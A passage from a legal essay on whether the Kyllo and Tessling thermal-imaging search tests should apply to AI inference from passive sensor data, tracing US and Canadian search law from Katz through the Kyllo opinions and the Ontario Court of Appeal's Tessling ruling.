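# Whether the Kyllo and Tessling tests for thermal surveillance should govern AI inference from passive sensor data

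## The law of searches and passive sensing before 2001

The Kyllo and Tessling tests are rules for deciding whether police have searched a home when they aim a sensor at it from outside. Both come from cases in which police measured heat escaping from a home where they suspected someone was growing marijuana. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that measuring a home's heat from the street was a search. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that taking a heat picture of a home from an aeroplane was not a search, because the picture revealed too little about the man who lived there.

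An AI model trained on enough examples can now take heat, radio, electricity or video signals that mean nothing to the officer who collected them and produce a statement about the people indoors. That statement is an inference, meaning a conclusion about a person drawn from a measurement that does not show it directly. Neither Kyllo nor Tessling involved such a model. Both courts reasoned from older cases about telephone booths, radio beepers, aircraft and records held by third parties.

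### Two guarantees against the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people "in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, and it allows warrants only on "probable cause". Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, in force since 1982, gives everyone the right to be secure against unreasonable search or seizure.

Both provisions bind the state, not private parties. A power company that studies its customers' consumption for its own purposes breaches neither, nor does a neighbour with an infrared camera, though a statute or a privacy suit may stop either. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court left a person's right to be let alone by other people largely to the law of the individual states. The Constitution matters again once the police ask the company for its data.

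The Fourth Amendment and section 8 of the Canadian Charter forbid only unreasonable searches, so a court must first decide whether the police conducted a search at all. If they did not, the constitutional inquiry ends. The police then need no warrant or suspicion, and they may do the same to every house in the street. If they did conduct a search, they normally needed a warrant beforehand. To get one, American police must show probable cause, roughly a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. Canadian police need reasonable and probable grounds to believe that someone has committed an offence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains current American law in the same order, starting with whether a search occurred.

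The legal consequences of calling something a search may have influenced some decisions about what counts as one. In Kyllo, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that looking at a house from the street could have been considered a reasonable search, but the Court had held that it was not a search at all. He suggested that the Court may have done this to protect its rule that searches without a warrant are presumptively unconstitutional.

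An unlawful search can cost the prosecution its evidence. *Emerging Legal and Ethical Issues in Advanced Remote Sensing Technology* (Slonecker, Shaw and Lillesand 1998), written for specialists in aerial and satellite imaging, traces this rule in federal prosecutions to *Weeks v. United States* (1914). Canadian judges have more discretion because section 24(2) of the Charter requires them to exclude the evidence only if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. In the thermal-imaging cases, the police had typically used the image to get a warrant. A ruling against the scan did not necessarily free the defendant, because the judge could strike the image from the officer's sworn application and decide whether the rest still justified the warrant.

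### From a warm wall to a conclusion

Several steps lie between a warm wall and a criminal charge, and a legal rule can take hold at any of them.

A marijuana grower's high-intensity lamps heat a room, which heats its outer wall, so that part of the wall gives off more infrared radiation than the wall beside it. This radiation is an emanation, meaning heat, sound, smell or a radio signal that leaves a person or building and that someone outside can measure. A thermal camera's detector measures the radiation, and processing then turns the readings into a picture in which hot surfaces look white and cool ones grey or black.

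The next step is to judge what the pattern resembles, which a person did in the 1990s. In *United States v. Ishmael* (1995), a case before the Fifth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, an officer was investigating a Texas couple with a hidden laboratory under a steel building. He showed his recordings to two thermographers from the Drug Enforcement Administration, and both judged that the couple were growing marijuana. A trained model can now do that job, producing a label or a probability. Finally, an officer combines the output with tips, electricity bills and other evidence to decide what is going on inside.

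Some of these steps are much more reliable than others. The physics is reliable because the heat leaving a section of wall depends directly on the sources close behind it, as the Tenth Circuit explained in *United States v. Cusumano* (1995). Interpreting the pattern is harder, since a sauna or a badly insulated corner may also show up white. Context does not always settle the matter either. The trial judge in *Ishmael* remarked that, without the heat readings, the evidence also fitted a couple developing a new strain of African violets.

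A hot spot means little without a comparison. Judge Monroe McKay, dissenting in part in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Cusumano* (1996), objected that police experts scanned the homes of a suspect's neighbours to get a baseline. The police measured these people because of where they lived. An AI model's training data provide the same kind of baseline on a far larger scale.

Slonecker and colleagues listed neural networks among the techniques that were already drawing more information out of imagery, and they expected further gains from "fusion", the combined analysis of different kinds of data. New techniques can therefore reveal more from an old measurement of a house without anyone measuring it again.

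Thermal cameras and microphones are passive sensors, which record energy already present and send out none of their own. Radar is active because it transmits radio waves and reads the echo. Several courts gave weight to this difference, reasoning that a device that sends no beam into a house does not intrude on it. But whether a sensor transmits is a poor guide to how much it reveals, since a good microphone transmits nothing and can pick up every word spoken in a room.

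### Sound, beepers, aircraft and records

Charles Katz telephoned betting information from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. Without a warrant, FBI agents attached a listening and recording device to the outside of the public booth he used. Under the older law this was not a search, because in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) the U.S. Supreme Court had approved a wiretap that involved no trespass on the defendant's property. The Court abandoned the trespass requirement in *Katz v. United States* (1967), writing that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". The Amendment does not cover what a person knowingly exposes to the public, but it may cover what he tries to keep private, even in a public place.

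According to the judgment on FindLaw, the agents made six recordings of about three minutes each, and only at times when they expected Katz to call. The Court did not count this restraint in their favor because the agents, not a magistrate, had set the limits.

The Katz test comes from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion. Under this test, a search occurs when the state intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning that the person actually expects privacy and society is prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. According to Teaching American History's *Katz v. US*, the Court held in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that this test had been added to the older trespass test.

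For sensing, the most important fact in Katz is the device's location. It picked up sound at the outer surface of the booth, and the Court held that it made no constitutional difference that the device did not penetrate the wall. Harlan's second requirement is the weak point of his test. Critics have long called the test circular because what people can reasonably expect depends partly on what courts let the police do.

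In *Hunter v. Southam Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada drew on *Katz* to hold that section 8 of the Charter protects a reasonable expectation of privacy. Competition investigators had come to search the offices of the Edmonton Journal under a statute that let a member of the Restrictive Trade Practices Commission, which had investigative duties of its own, approve the search. The Court struck down that power. It held that, where feasible, the state must get approval in advance from someone able to act judicially, based on sworn evidence that establishes reasonable and probable grounds. A search without a warrant is presumed unreasonable unless the state shows otherwise.

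Two American cases about beepers, which are small radio transmitters, then distinguished tracking in public from tracking inside a home. In *United States v. Knotts* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1983), Minnesota officers hid a beeper in a five-gallon container of chloroform, with the seller's consent, and tracked it to a cabin in Wisconsin. They lost both the car and the signal on the way, but a helicopter picked up the signal about an hour later. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads and the police were free to enhance their senses with technology. Knotts objected that this reasoning would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. The Court answered that it could consider different principles if such "dragnet-type" practices ever occurred.

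In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that agents conducted a search when they used a beeper to check that a can of ether was still inside a rented house in Taos, New Mexico. The beeper revealed only that the can was there, but this was enough because an agent would otherwise have had to enter the house to find out. The prosecution could still use its evidence because the warrant application was sufficient without the beeper readings.

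Karo also held that giving someone a can with an unmonitored beeper inside was not a search, because it created only the potential for an invasion of privacy. By the same reasoning, an officer who walks down the street with a powerful microphone switched off searches nobody. The holding does not clearly settle whether police conduct a search when they record sensor data but have not yet analysed it, since they have used the sensor but not yet learned the private fact. The analogy between beepers and heat is also limited, because the police supplied the beeper's signal themselves, whereas a warm wall radiates whether or not anyone is investigating.

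The aerial cases depended on what the public could see or do. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), two fences, six and ten feet high, hid a back garden from the street, so officers flew over it at 1,000 feet and saw marijuana with the naked eye. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not a search. On the same day, in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*, it reached the same result for aerial photographs of a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan. The Environmental Protection Agency had hired a commercial photographer, who used a precision mapping camera from as low as 1,200 feet. The majority reasoned that the pictures showed no intimate details and that anyone with an aeroplane and such a camera could have taken them.

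The majority in Dow qualified its ruling by stressing that the plant did not adjoin a private home. It also warned, in a passage the Fifth Circuit later quoted, that using "highly sophisticated surveillance equipment not generally available to the public" might require a warrant. Lower courts thus had two criteria for judging a new sensor: how intimate its results were and how easily the public could get one. These criteria can conflict, because a cheap, widely sold device may reveal a great deal.

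The remaining cases concern the third-party doctrine, under which a person usually loses Fourth Amendment protection for information voluntarily given to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of his account. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this to the numbers a person dials, which the caller conveys to the telephone company's equipment. The Court reasoned that by using the phone, Smith had assumed the risk that the company would pass the numbers to the police, and it later quoted this reasoning with approval in *Knotts*. The doctrine mattered in marijuana cases from the start. In *Ishmael*, the officer subpoenaed the couple's telephone and electricity records, and the electricity records showed extremely high consumption in the hidden laboratory.

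### Thermal imagers in the courts, 1991 to 1999

In *United States v. Penny-Feeney* (1991), a federal trial court in Hawaii set the pattern by finding that thermal imaging was not a search. The court treated the recorded heat as "waste heat" that the occupants had let go, much as people leave rubbish at the kerb, and described the imager as passive and non-intrusive. The Eighth and Eleventh Circuits in 1994 and the Seventh in 1995 also found no search, relying heavily on how crude the images were.

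Ishmael is usually counted among the decisions for the government, but it is weak authority about homes. The Fifth Circuit doubted the comparison between escaping heat and rubbish left for collection. The Ishmaels had argued that a householder can choose not to put a bag on the kerb but cannot stop a warm building from losing heat. The judges accepted that the couple expected privacy in their laboratory. They ruled for the government because the imager showed no intimate details and the building stood in an "open field", 200 to 300 yards from the couple's mobile home.

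The Supreme Court of Washington disagreed with these courts in *State v. Young* (1994), holding that thermal imaging of a home required a warrant under both the state and federal constitutions. In October 1995 a three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit also held that a warrant was required. In that case, Christopher Cusumano and Robert Porco had grown marijuana in the basement of a rented house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and a scan had found hot spots on the roof, along the garage wall and near the front door. The panel thought that other courts had asked the wrong question, because people care about privacy in the activities that produce waste heat, not in the heat itself. It reasoned that the only purpose of using the imager was to learn about those activities.

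The panel's best argument was a rereading of Katz. The device on the phone booth had recorded vibrations that reached the outside of the booth, which could just as well be called waste sound. If occupants abandon whatever energy escapes, the FBI should have won that case. This reply to the abandonment theory is hard to answer, but it is weaker against the argument that the imager was too crude, because a microphone recovers the words themselves while a hot spot has several possible explanations. The panel answered that argument separately, noting that even this imager, together with the rough layout of the house, had let the police conclude that the men were growing plants in the basement.

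Seven months later, in 1996, the full Tenth Circuit vacated the panel's opinion and declined to decide whether the scan was a search. Thirteen facts in the detective's application justified the warrant without the scan, including a musty smell, electricity use at twice the local norm and a delivery of 500 gallons of diesel fuel. McKay, who had written the panel's opinion, protested that the court was avoiding its duty. He warned of future "passive" devices that would use "computer-assisted images" to re-create everything people do at home.

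In 1998, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Danny Kyllo, an Oregon man whose home federal agents had scanned from the street with a thermal imager. The court withdrew that opinion, one judge left the panel, and in 1999 the reconstituted panel held that the scan had exposed only "amorphous 'hot spots'" and no intimate details of Kyllo's life. When Kyllo took his case to the Supreme Court, every federal appeals court with a standing decision on thermal imaging had sided with the police.

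## Kyllo, 2001: measuring a home's heat is a search

In 1991 William Elliott, an agent of the federal Bureau of Land Management, was investigating Sam Shook, who helped people grow marijuana indoors and then bought the crop from them. The investigation led to Danny Kyllo, who lived in the middle unit of a triplex on Rhododendron Drive in Florence, Oregon, where Shook's daughter also lived. According to *Brief for the United States*, the government's written argument to the U.S. Supreme Court by Waxman, Robinson and colleagues, Elliott had two pieces of evidence about Kyllo before anyone measured any heat. An informant had overheard Kyllo say, about two years earlier, that he had marijuana for sale, and subpoenaed utility records showed abnormally high electricity use at his address from May to December 1991.

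At 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, Elliott parked across the street, and Dan Haas, a sergeant in the Oregon National Guard, pointed an Agema Thermovision 210 thermal imager at the triplex from the passenger seat. They then scanned the back of the building from the street behind it. The scans took a few minutes in total. They went at night because the sun's warmth can distort the results. The Agema 210 shows only relative warmth, not temperatures, so they used the neighbours' homes as the baseline. The roof over Kyllo's garage and one side wall looked hot compared with the rest of his home, and his home looked much warmer than the other two units.

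Elliott concluded that Kyllo was growing marijuana under halide lights. A magistrate judge issued a search warrant based on the tips, the utility bills and the scan, and agents found more than 100 plants. Kyllo pleaded guilty on condition that he could still challenge the evidence on appeal, and was sentenced to 63 months.

The two sides disagreed about what the scan had shown. Kyllo's lawyer, Kenneth Lerner, told the justices to look for three evenly spaced circles of light along the roof, which he said were the heat of the lamps (*Danny Lee Kyllo v. United States of America*, U.S. Supreme Court oral argument transcript, 2001). Michael Dreeben, for the government, replied that the video showed no such thing and that no witness had drawn that conclusion from it. Still images from Kyllo's own expert give reason to be careful with either account, because the same radiation could produce a nearly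 blank picture or an incriminating one, depending on how the operator set the imager. At the default settings, only the outline of the house is visible. With the gain and contrast turned up, the walls and roof look hotter than they were.

On June 11, 2001, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Kyllo. Antonin Scalia wrote the majority opinion, joined by David Souter, Clarence Thomas, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer. John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy. The majority sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the tips and utility bills justified the warrant without the scan.

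Requiring a warrant for the imager creates a problem that a justice raised at oral argument, because police who have enough evidence to get a warrant probably do not need the imager. Another justice asked whether a lower level of suspicion might be enough for a device so much less intrusive than entering the house. Lerner, Kyllo's lawyer, resisted the idea, and the Court did not create such a rule. The government had argued that easy scanning could protect privacy, because officers who found no unusual heat might drop their plan to enter a house.

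### The four elements of the test

Scalia wanted something firmer than the question from *Katz*, which asks what privacy a person can reasonably expect. He conceded that this question was hard to answer for telephone booths and cars. For the inside of a home, he thought, the common law had long supplied a minimum expectation of privacy that everyone accepted as reasonable. Stevens, who meant to show how far the resulting rule reached, split it into four numbered elements:

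1. The police use "sense-enhancing technology".
2. They obtain "any information regarding the interior of the home".
3. They could not otherwise have got that information without physically entering a constitutionally protected area.
4. The technology is "not in general public use", a condition that the majority introduced with the words "at least where".

The rule covers only observation that uses technology, so an officer on the pavement may look at a house like anyone else. But it sets no threshold for how simple a tool must be to fall outside it. At oral argument, Lerner accepted that an officer could use eyeglasses, or hold out a thermometer on a long pole from the house next door, but he was much less sure about binoculars.

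Stevens also objected that the new rule would cover machines that reveal very little. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Court had held that a trained dog's sniff of luggage was not a search, because it discloses only whether narcotics are present. Under the new rule, Stevens argued, police would need a warrant to use a machine that did the dog's job from outside a house, or one that detected deadly bacteria or a new explosive. The majority did not answer this objection.

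The second element covers "any information regarding the interior of the home", so the majority counted the relative heat of Kyllo's rooms and refused to ask how much it mattered. Stevens denied that the scan had produced any such information, since it recorded only outside surfaces. He imagined an officer who uses an infrared camera at night to watch a man carry a pizza in through a side door. On the majority's reasoning, he argued, the officer searches the home by inferring that somebody who likes pizza is now inside. The example is weaker than it looks, because the man was outdoors and nobody would have had to enter the house to see him. Still, "regarding" is vague, and the majority did little to clarify it. Stevens also thought this element was too narrow, because it covered homes but not offices or even the telephone booth in *Katz*.

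Whether the police would otherwise have had to enter the home depends on how else they could have detected the heat. Scalia suggested to Lerner that they could have waited for snow and watched where it melted first on the roof. Lerner answered that it seldom snows on the Oregon coast. Stevens also cited melting snow in his dissent, adding that rain evaporates faster from a warm surface and that a neighbour might feel the heat.

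By then Scalia considered snowmelt "quite irrelevant". The police might learn how many people live in a house by watching it all year, he wrote, but that does not entitle them to break in and count. He added that nobody outside on the night of the scan could have perceived the relative heat of Kyllo's home without an imager. Scalia's approach restricts the police far more than Stevens's, which treats a fact as already public if passers-by could detect it in some weather.

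The electricity bills are a harder problem than the snow because the police had actually obtained them, and without entering the house. Lerner conceded that *Miller* and *Smith*, the cases on records held by third parties, entitled them to do so. When a justice asked what the imager had added, he replied that a bill shows only total consumption, which also depends on laundry, showers and appliances, whereas the scan located the heat in particular parts of the house. That was a fair answer for the monthly bills of 1991. The opinion leaves open how to treat company records detailed enough to reveal what the sensor would have.

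### Scalia's arguments and Stevens's replies

The government mainly argued that the imager had detected only heat on the outside of the house. Stevens accepted this argument and distinguished "off-the-wall" observation from "through-the-wall" surveillance. Scalia replied that this distinction would exempt almost any sensor. A powerful directional microphone picks up only sound that has already left the house, and a satellite camera picks up only light that has already left it. The Court had rejected such reasoning in *Katz*, and reviving it would leave homeowners "at the mercy of advancing technology".

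Scalia admitted that the Agema 210 was crude, but he wanted a rule that would also cover its successors. He cited a Justice Department website listing projects for a radar system that could see through walls, a handheld ultrasound device and a "Radar Flashlight" to detect people behind interior walls. He added that even the best thermal imagers would still measure heat coming off the wall, so exempting that kind of measurement would exempt those devices too, however much they revealed.

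Stevens answered that *Katz* was about content. The listening device had given the FBI Katz's words, which put the agents in the same position as someone inside the booth. In his view, the scan of Kyllo's house was more like a device that measured only the volume of sound leaving the booth, and heat, like the smell of cooking, enters the public domain when it leaves a building. Stevens would have required a warrant only when technology gave its user "the functional equivalent of actual presence" in the place. He also thought officials provided a useful public service by monitoring smoke, odorless gases and radioactive emissions, and he feared that the majority's rule would hinder that work.

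Scalia replied that if the police could not have judged the volume of sound without being in the booth, then a device that measures it substitutes for being there. He quoted Stevens's separate opinion in *Karo*, in which Stevens observed that a bathtub is less private with a plumber in the room "even if his back is turned". Stevens was inconsistent. Still, learning that a man is talking is a smaller intrusion than learning what he says, and the majority's rule does not distinguish between them.

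The parties were closer on future devices than the vote suggests. When Stevens asked at the argument whether *Katz* would apply if the imager could tell a marijuana operation from a hot shower or a sun lamp, Dreeben said it would. When Ginsburg asked about a device that could distinguish a lamp from a shower, he called that "a very different case". The government's position therefore depended heavily on the imager's inability to tell one source of heat from another. Waxman and colleagues insisted in their brief that saunas, pottery kilns and high-intensity lights have no distinctive "heat signatures". Better analysis of the same radiation that could separate these sources would weaken the government's case, even if the sensor stayed the same.

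The government's other main argument, which relied on the aerial photographs in *Dow Chemical*, was that the scan had revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that *Dow* concerned a factory. In a home, he wrote, "all details are intimate details", because the whole area is closed to the government. An officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still conducted a search. In *Karo* the only thing detected was a can of ether, and in *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987) the officers learned only a turntable's registration number. Scalia treated the warmth of Kyllo's home as the same kind of detail. This reasoning protects the home as a place, whatever the police learn about it. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to follow that approach in *Tessling*.

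Stevens considered the privacy interest "at best trivial". He wrote that people insulate their houses to keep heat in, and that the rare homeowner who produces extraordinary heat and wants to hide it can add more insulation. He doubted that people would even care if someone noticed how warm their walls were. That is plausible, but a householder who doesn't care about the reading may care a great deal about what the police will conclude from it. As Souter told Dreeben, the whole point of the scan was to work out, with high probability, what the heat revealed about its source inside the building.

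Scalia then argued that a rule limited to intimate details would be unworkable even if it were right in principle. A sophisticated device does not necessarily reveal more intimate details than a crude one. The crude Agema 210 might disclose when "the lady of the house takes her daily sauna and bath", while a far better machine might show only that someone had left a closet light on. So a rule that approved any device unable to make out objects smaller than 36 by 36 inches would not protect intimacy. Courts would have to decide which household activities were intimate, and an officer would find out only after the scan whether it had been legal.

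Kyllo's brief had mentioned saunas, and they came up again at oral argument. One justice told Dreeben that he usually spent three or four hours a day in his Finnish sauna while people thought he was working, and that he did not want them to find out. Dreeben answered that the imager would not reveal what was going on inside. The justice replied that it would reveal that the room was hot, which was exactly what the police wanted to know.

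Stevens objected that the sauna example assumed abilities the imager did not have, since it had identified no person or object inside the home. He was right about the scan of Kyllo's home, because a few minutes of blurred images of a hot wall cannot distinguish a sauna from a kiln. But he was judging the scan by its results, while Scalia was concerned with what an officer can know before switching the imager on. At oral argument, Rehnquist had also focused on results, telling Lerner that the Court decides "what was actually done, not what something was capable of doing". Lerner warned that the justices would then have to return to the subject every few years. Stevens preferred to leave future devices to legislators, and his dissent gave the police little help in the meantime. The difficulty grows when someone records the signal first and analyses it later, because the officer using the sensor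 cannot know what a future program will find in the recording.

### Whether an inference can be a search

The imager detected heat, and Elliott concluded that the heat meant marijuana. Waxman and colleagues argued that his reasoning could not turn a lawful observation into a search. They said police may infer a fire in the fireplace from chimney smoke, a television from a satellite dish, and an Italian dinner from the smell of garlic and oregano. Scalia added at the argument that officers who watch people carry hot dogs into a house every day may deduce that someone there is eating them.

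Souter thought this principle did not support as much as the government claimed. As he understood Dreeben, using a device was not a search if its output required many steps of reasoning, but was a search if it required few, as with the bug in *Katz*. Dreeben said his argument was more complicated than that. He also relied on the facts that everyone knows houses lose heat and that the power company knows how much energy a home uses.

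A short exchange in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinions, over whether an inference can be a search, matters more for AI than anything else in the case. Justice Stevens, dissenting, noted that in the majority's own statement of facts the imager "showed" warm surfaces and the officers "concluded" that Kyllo was growing marijuana. He wrote that it would be "quite absurd" to call the officers' thoughts searches, whether they rightly inferred marijuana or wrongly inferred a sauna. He argued that their conclusions were at least as indirect as those police may draw from discarded rubbish, dialled telephone numbers or utility records. He accused the majority of assuming, for the first time in the Court's history, that an inference could violate the Fourth Amendment.

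Scalia read this as a claim that nothing learned through inference can be the product of a search. He replied that this would legalise even the through-the-wall devices that Stevens wanted to restrict, because radar and ultrasound do not produce "an 8-by-10 Kodak glossy that needs no analysis" and someone has to interpret their output too. He added that the police in *Karo* had inferred from a beeper's signal that the can of ether was in the house, and the Court had still found a search.

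Stevens objected in his third footnote that Scalia had misstated his argument. He had argued that an inference "cannot be a search", not that it "insulates" one. He added that the illegal act in *Karo* was monitoring a beeper inside a private home, not anything the agents thought afterwards.

In his fourth footnote, Scalia replied that if he had misunderstood the dissent's point, it was in a good-faith effort to make it relevant to the case. If the dissent meant only that an inference is not a search, he wrote, "we certainly agree". But Kyllo was challenging the measurement of heat coming from his house, and the majority held that this measurement was a search.

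All nine justices therefore accepted that an inference alone is not a search. They also agreed that a measurement that is otherwise a search remains one even if police must draw an inference from it. They disagreed over whether measuring the heat of Kyllo's walls from the street was a search.

This makes Kyllo a rule about measurement. Scanning a home is a search even if the officer draws the wrong conclusion from the scan, or none at all. Under the same rule, police can correctly deduce something deeply private from data they lawfully hold without conducting a search. Kyllo's warrant requirement applies when they aim the sensor. It gives no reason to require a warrant for analysing the data later, even with a better program, and even if they needed no warrant to collect the data. Later decisions on phone-location data, including the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026),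 extended protection to records held by companies, but in those cases too, the search was the acquisition of the data.

The line between measuring and inferring is less clear than it appears in the footnotes. A measurement falls under the rule only if it yields information about the inside of the home, and the Agema 210 measured the outside. Scalia wrote that the imager "reveals the relative heat of various rooms", but inferring a room's heat from a wall's already takes some reasoning. Dreeben had listed the ways that inference could go wrong: the wall might have absorbed sunlight, the insulation might be uneven, and nobody knew what the neighbours were doing to make their units look cool. Souter replied that, unless someone had insulated the house "whimsically", the pattern supported a probable conclusion about the inside.

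So whether a measurement counts as a search depends partly on what can be inferred from it, even though the inference is not itself a search. Stevens noticed this dependence, but he overstated it when he complained that the majority equated analysis with entering the house. Inferring a hot room from a hot wall takes one short step. The opinion does not settle whether a measurement also counts as a search when only a long and uncertain chain of reasoning connects it to anything indoors.

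### General public use

The fourth element is the public-use proviso, which may withdraw protection once enough people use a device. Scalia wrote that using a device is a search "at least" where the device is uncommon, which leaves open whether using a common one is also a search. Stevens read the proviso to mean that protection "apparently dissipates" as soon as the technology comes into general use.

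He then applied it to the facts. According to the trial record, the manufacturer had made close to 1,000 units of the Agema 210 and 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor. There were another 5,000 to 6,000 units of a competing product. In total, there were between 10,000 and 12,000 imagers, or about one for every 25,000 Americans at the time. Few people had one, but anyone could rent one from "half a dozen national companies" by calling a toll-free number. Whether thermal imagers were in general public use in 2001 thus depends on whether the phrase refers to owning a device, being able to get one, or using it on houses. The majority did not say which it meant. Stevens suggested that the trial court should at least hold a hearing on the question.

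The proviso is even odder because neither side had based its case on it. Souter asked Lerner whether the constitutional analysis would change if every schoolchild had a five-dollar thermal imager. "I would hope not," Lerner said. Dreeben told the Court that the case did not depend on how widespread thermal imaging was. In its brief, the government pointed out that the Cadillac De Ville already came with a thermal night-vision system, but conceded that police may not turn a device on a home just because shops sell it, since many highly intrusive devices are for sale. The idea had more support on the bench. One justice observed that every bird watcher has binoculars and every Boy Scout has a flashlight, then asked who had a thermal imager and answered, "Nobody, except a few."

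Stevens called the proviso "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy will probably grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get, yet protection would then lapse. The proviso also fits badly with Scalia's stated aim of preserving the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Nobody in 1791 could see the heat of a neighbour's attic, but the proviso would let police do so without a warrant once thermal imagers were in general public use.

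The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can the Police Now Use Thermal Imaging Devices Without a Warrant?* (2010), a post on a legal blog, suggests two reasons for the proviso. The Court may have thought it unreasonable to expect people not to use a technology that everybody has. Or it may have wanted to leave room for flashlights, which reveal things hidden in the dark and which courts had allowed the police to use since the 1920s. Stevens's objection is strong against the first reason, which makes a right against the government depend on the habits of one's neighbours. It is weaker against the second, but an exception for flashlights need not extend to every device in general public use.

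Scalia defended the "general public use" factor only in footnote 6. He wrote that Stevens's quarrel was with precedent, citing *Ciraolo*, where the Court had relied on the fact that private and commercial flights were "routine". Because the majority could "quite confidently" say that thermal imaging was not routine, it declined to re-examine the factor in this case. The word "routine" suggests that actual use matters, which would explain why Scalia was not troubled that people could rent an imager by calling a toll-free number. But he set no threshold, and the footnote leaves a later court free to drop the factor.

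Imagers did become easier to get. By 2010, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, an infrared thermometer that reads one spot at a time cost about $50 on Amazon, and a full thermal camera started at around $2,000. The blogger scanned the walls of his own house from outside in winter with a $120 thermometer and could tell roughly where the radiators were, because the wall beside them was 5 to 10 degrees warmer. In 2014, KNKX reported that FLIR Systems had introduced the first thermal imager designed for smartphones.

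The blog post finds a decent case that police could already use such devices without a warrant, though its author was unsure, partly because he found it hard to decide what counted as the "device". If spot thermometers and thermal cameras are separate devices, the thermometer may be in general public use while the camera is not, even though a patient officer can get much the same information from either. The same problem arises when police feed pictures from a phone camera, which is in general public use, into a model that is not.

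## Tessling, 2004: what counts is what the heat reveals

The Supreme Court of Canada decided *R. v. Plant (R.S.)* (1993), a case about a marijuana grower's electricity use, eleven years before it considered a thermal camera in *Tessling*. An anonymous informant told Calgary police that someone was growing marijuana in a certain house. Officers found the house and walked around it without a warrant. They then searched the city utility's computer records and learned that Robert Plant's home used four times as much electricity as average. They obtained a warrant and found marijuana seedlings inside.

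The Court held that walking around the house breached section 8 of the Charter, because no emergency had kept the officers from getting a warrant first, but that looking up the electricity records did not. Justice John Sopinka, writing for six of the seven judges, held that the Constitution protects such records only if the information in them is "personal and confidential". He said section 8 should protect a "biographical core" of personal information that people in a free and democratic society would wish to keep from the state. This core includes "intimate details of the lifestyle and personal choices of the individual". Sopinka thought that electricity consumption reveals very little about how a person lives. He also relied on the seriousness of the offence and on Plant's relationship with the utility, which was commercial and not confidential.

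Justice Beverley McLachlin found the case "close to the line" but thought the police had needed a warrant for the records. The police could get them only through a special arrangement, and the records could show how many people lived in the house and what they were probably doing there. She said this was why the police had wanted them. Whether she was right depends partly on how detailed the records are, since a total for a billing period supports far fewer conclusions than readings taken every few minutes. The Court later approved a power company's monitoring of a homeowner, which police had requested without a warrant. ABlawg's *Is R v Gomboc really only about a homeowner's expectation of privacy* discusses that decision.

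### The flight over Kingsville

In February 1999 the RCMP, Canada's federal police, began investigating Walter Tessling of Kingsville, Ontario. Their evidence, as the Ontario Court of Appeal later described it, was thin. An untested informant told them that Tessling and a partner, Ken Illingworth, were producing and selling marijuana. A second informant, whose earlier tips had led to three drug charges, said that someone called Ken was supplying a known dealer with drugs in bulk near a farm Illingworth owned, but said nothing about Tessling. Ontario Hydro, the power company, reported normal metered electricity use at both men's properties, and officers who watched the buildings saw nothing suspicious. The police carried on because they thought the men might be bypassing the meters.

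On April 29, 1999, the RCMP flew over the properties in a plane with a Forward Looking Infra-Red (FLIR) camera, a type of thermal imager. The images showed heat patterns that could indicate a growing operation at Tessling's property and at one of Illingworth's. On May 5 a judge refused the RCMP's request for a warrant. Later that day a different judge granted one on a modified application, which relied on the two informants and the FLIR images. In Tessling's house the officers found marijuana worth between $15,000 and $22,500, two sets of scales, freezer bags and several guns.

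The trial judge accepted that a sauna, a hot tub, poor insulation or a furnace near a window might have explained the heat in the basement, but he saw "little possibility of an innocent coincidence". He held that the flight was not a search and convicted Tessling, who received six months for the drug offences and twelve for the weapons offences. At Illingworth's later trial, another judge quashed the warrant for lack of evidence. On Tessling's appeal, the Crown (the prosecution) conceded that the tips were not enough for a warrant without the FLIR images.

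### Abella: police photograph heat to learn what happens inside

In January 2003 the Court of Appeal unanimously ruled for Tessling. Justice Rosalie Abella began by saying that a person can reasonably expect privacy in what he does at home, and then asked whether the camera had intruded on it. The Crown argued that the police had merely watched the outside of a building. Abella answered that the heat came from inside, and that the "sole reason" police photograph it is to find out what is happening there. The police had to draw inferences from the image, but in her view this "does not change the nature of what is taking place".

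She found support in *R. v. Evans* (1996), in which officers knocked on a door intending to sniff for marijuana when the occupants opened it. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was a search, largely because of what the officers set out to learn. Smell drifts out of a house much as heat does. But Sopinka had also mentioned "overhead infrared photography" in *Evans* as an example of a lawful technique, which made the case an awkward precedent for her.

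Purpose alone cannot make something a search. Officers who count the visitors at a suspected dealer's front door also want to know what is going on inside, and the trial judge had rightly called that simple surveillance. Abella therefore added that the camera reveals more than ordinary observation. A passer-by can see snow melting on a roof, but cannot tell that the house is hotter than others nearby or that one room is using a lot of energy. This also let her distinguish *Plant*, because the utility in that case already had the information, while nobody could have known the heat pattern of Tessling's house without the camera.

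Canadian appeal courts had already protected householders more from aerial surveillance than the U.S. Supreme Court had in *Ciraolo*, the fenced-garden case. In *R. v. Kelly* (1999), which Abella discussed, the New Brunswick Court of Appeal held that police conducted an unreasonable search when they hovered in a helicopter about 30 feet above a man's garden. The only Canadian appeal decision on a FLIR camera, *R. v. Hutchings* (1996), concerned a barn, and the judges said they might decide differently if the device extended an officer's sight or hearing into a residence.

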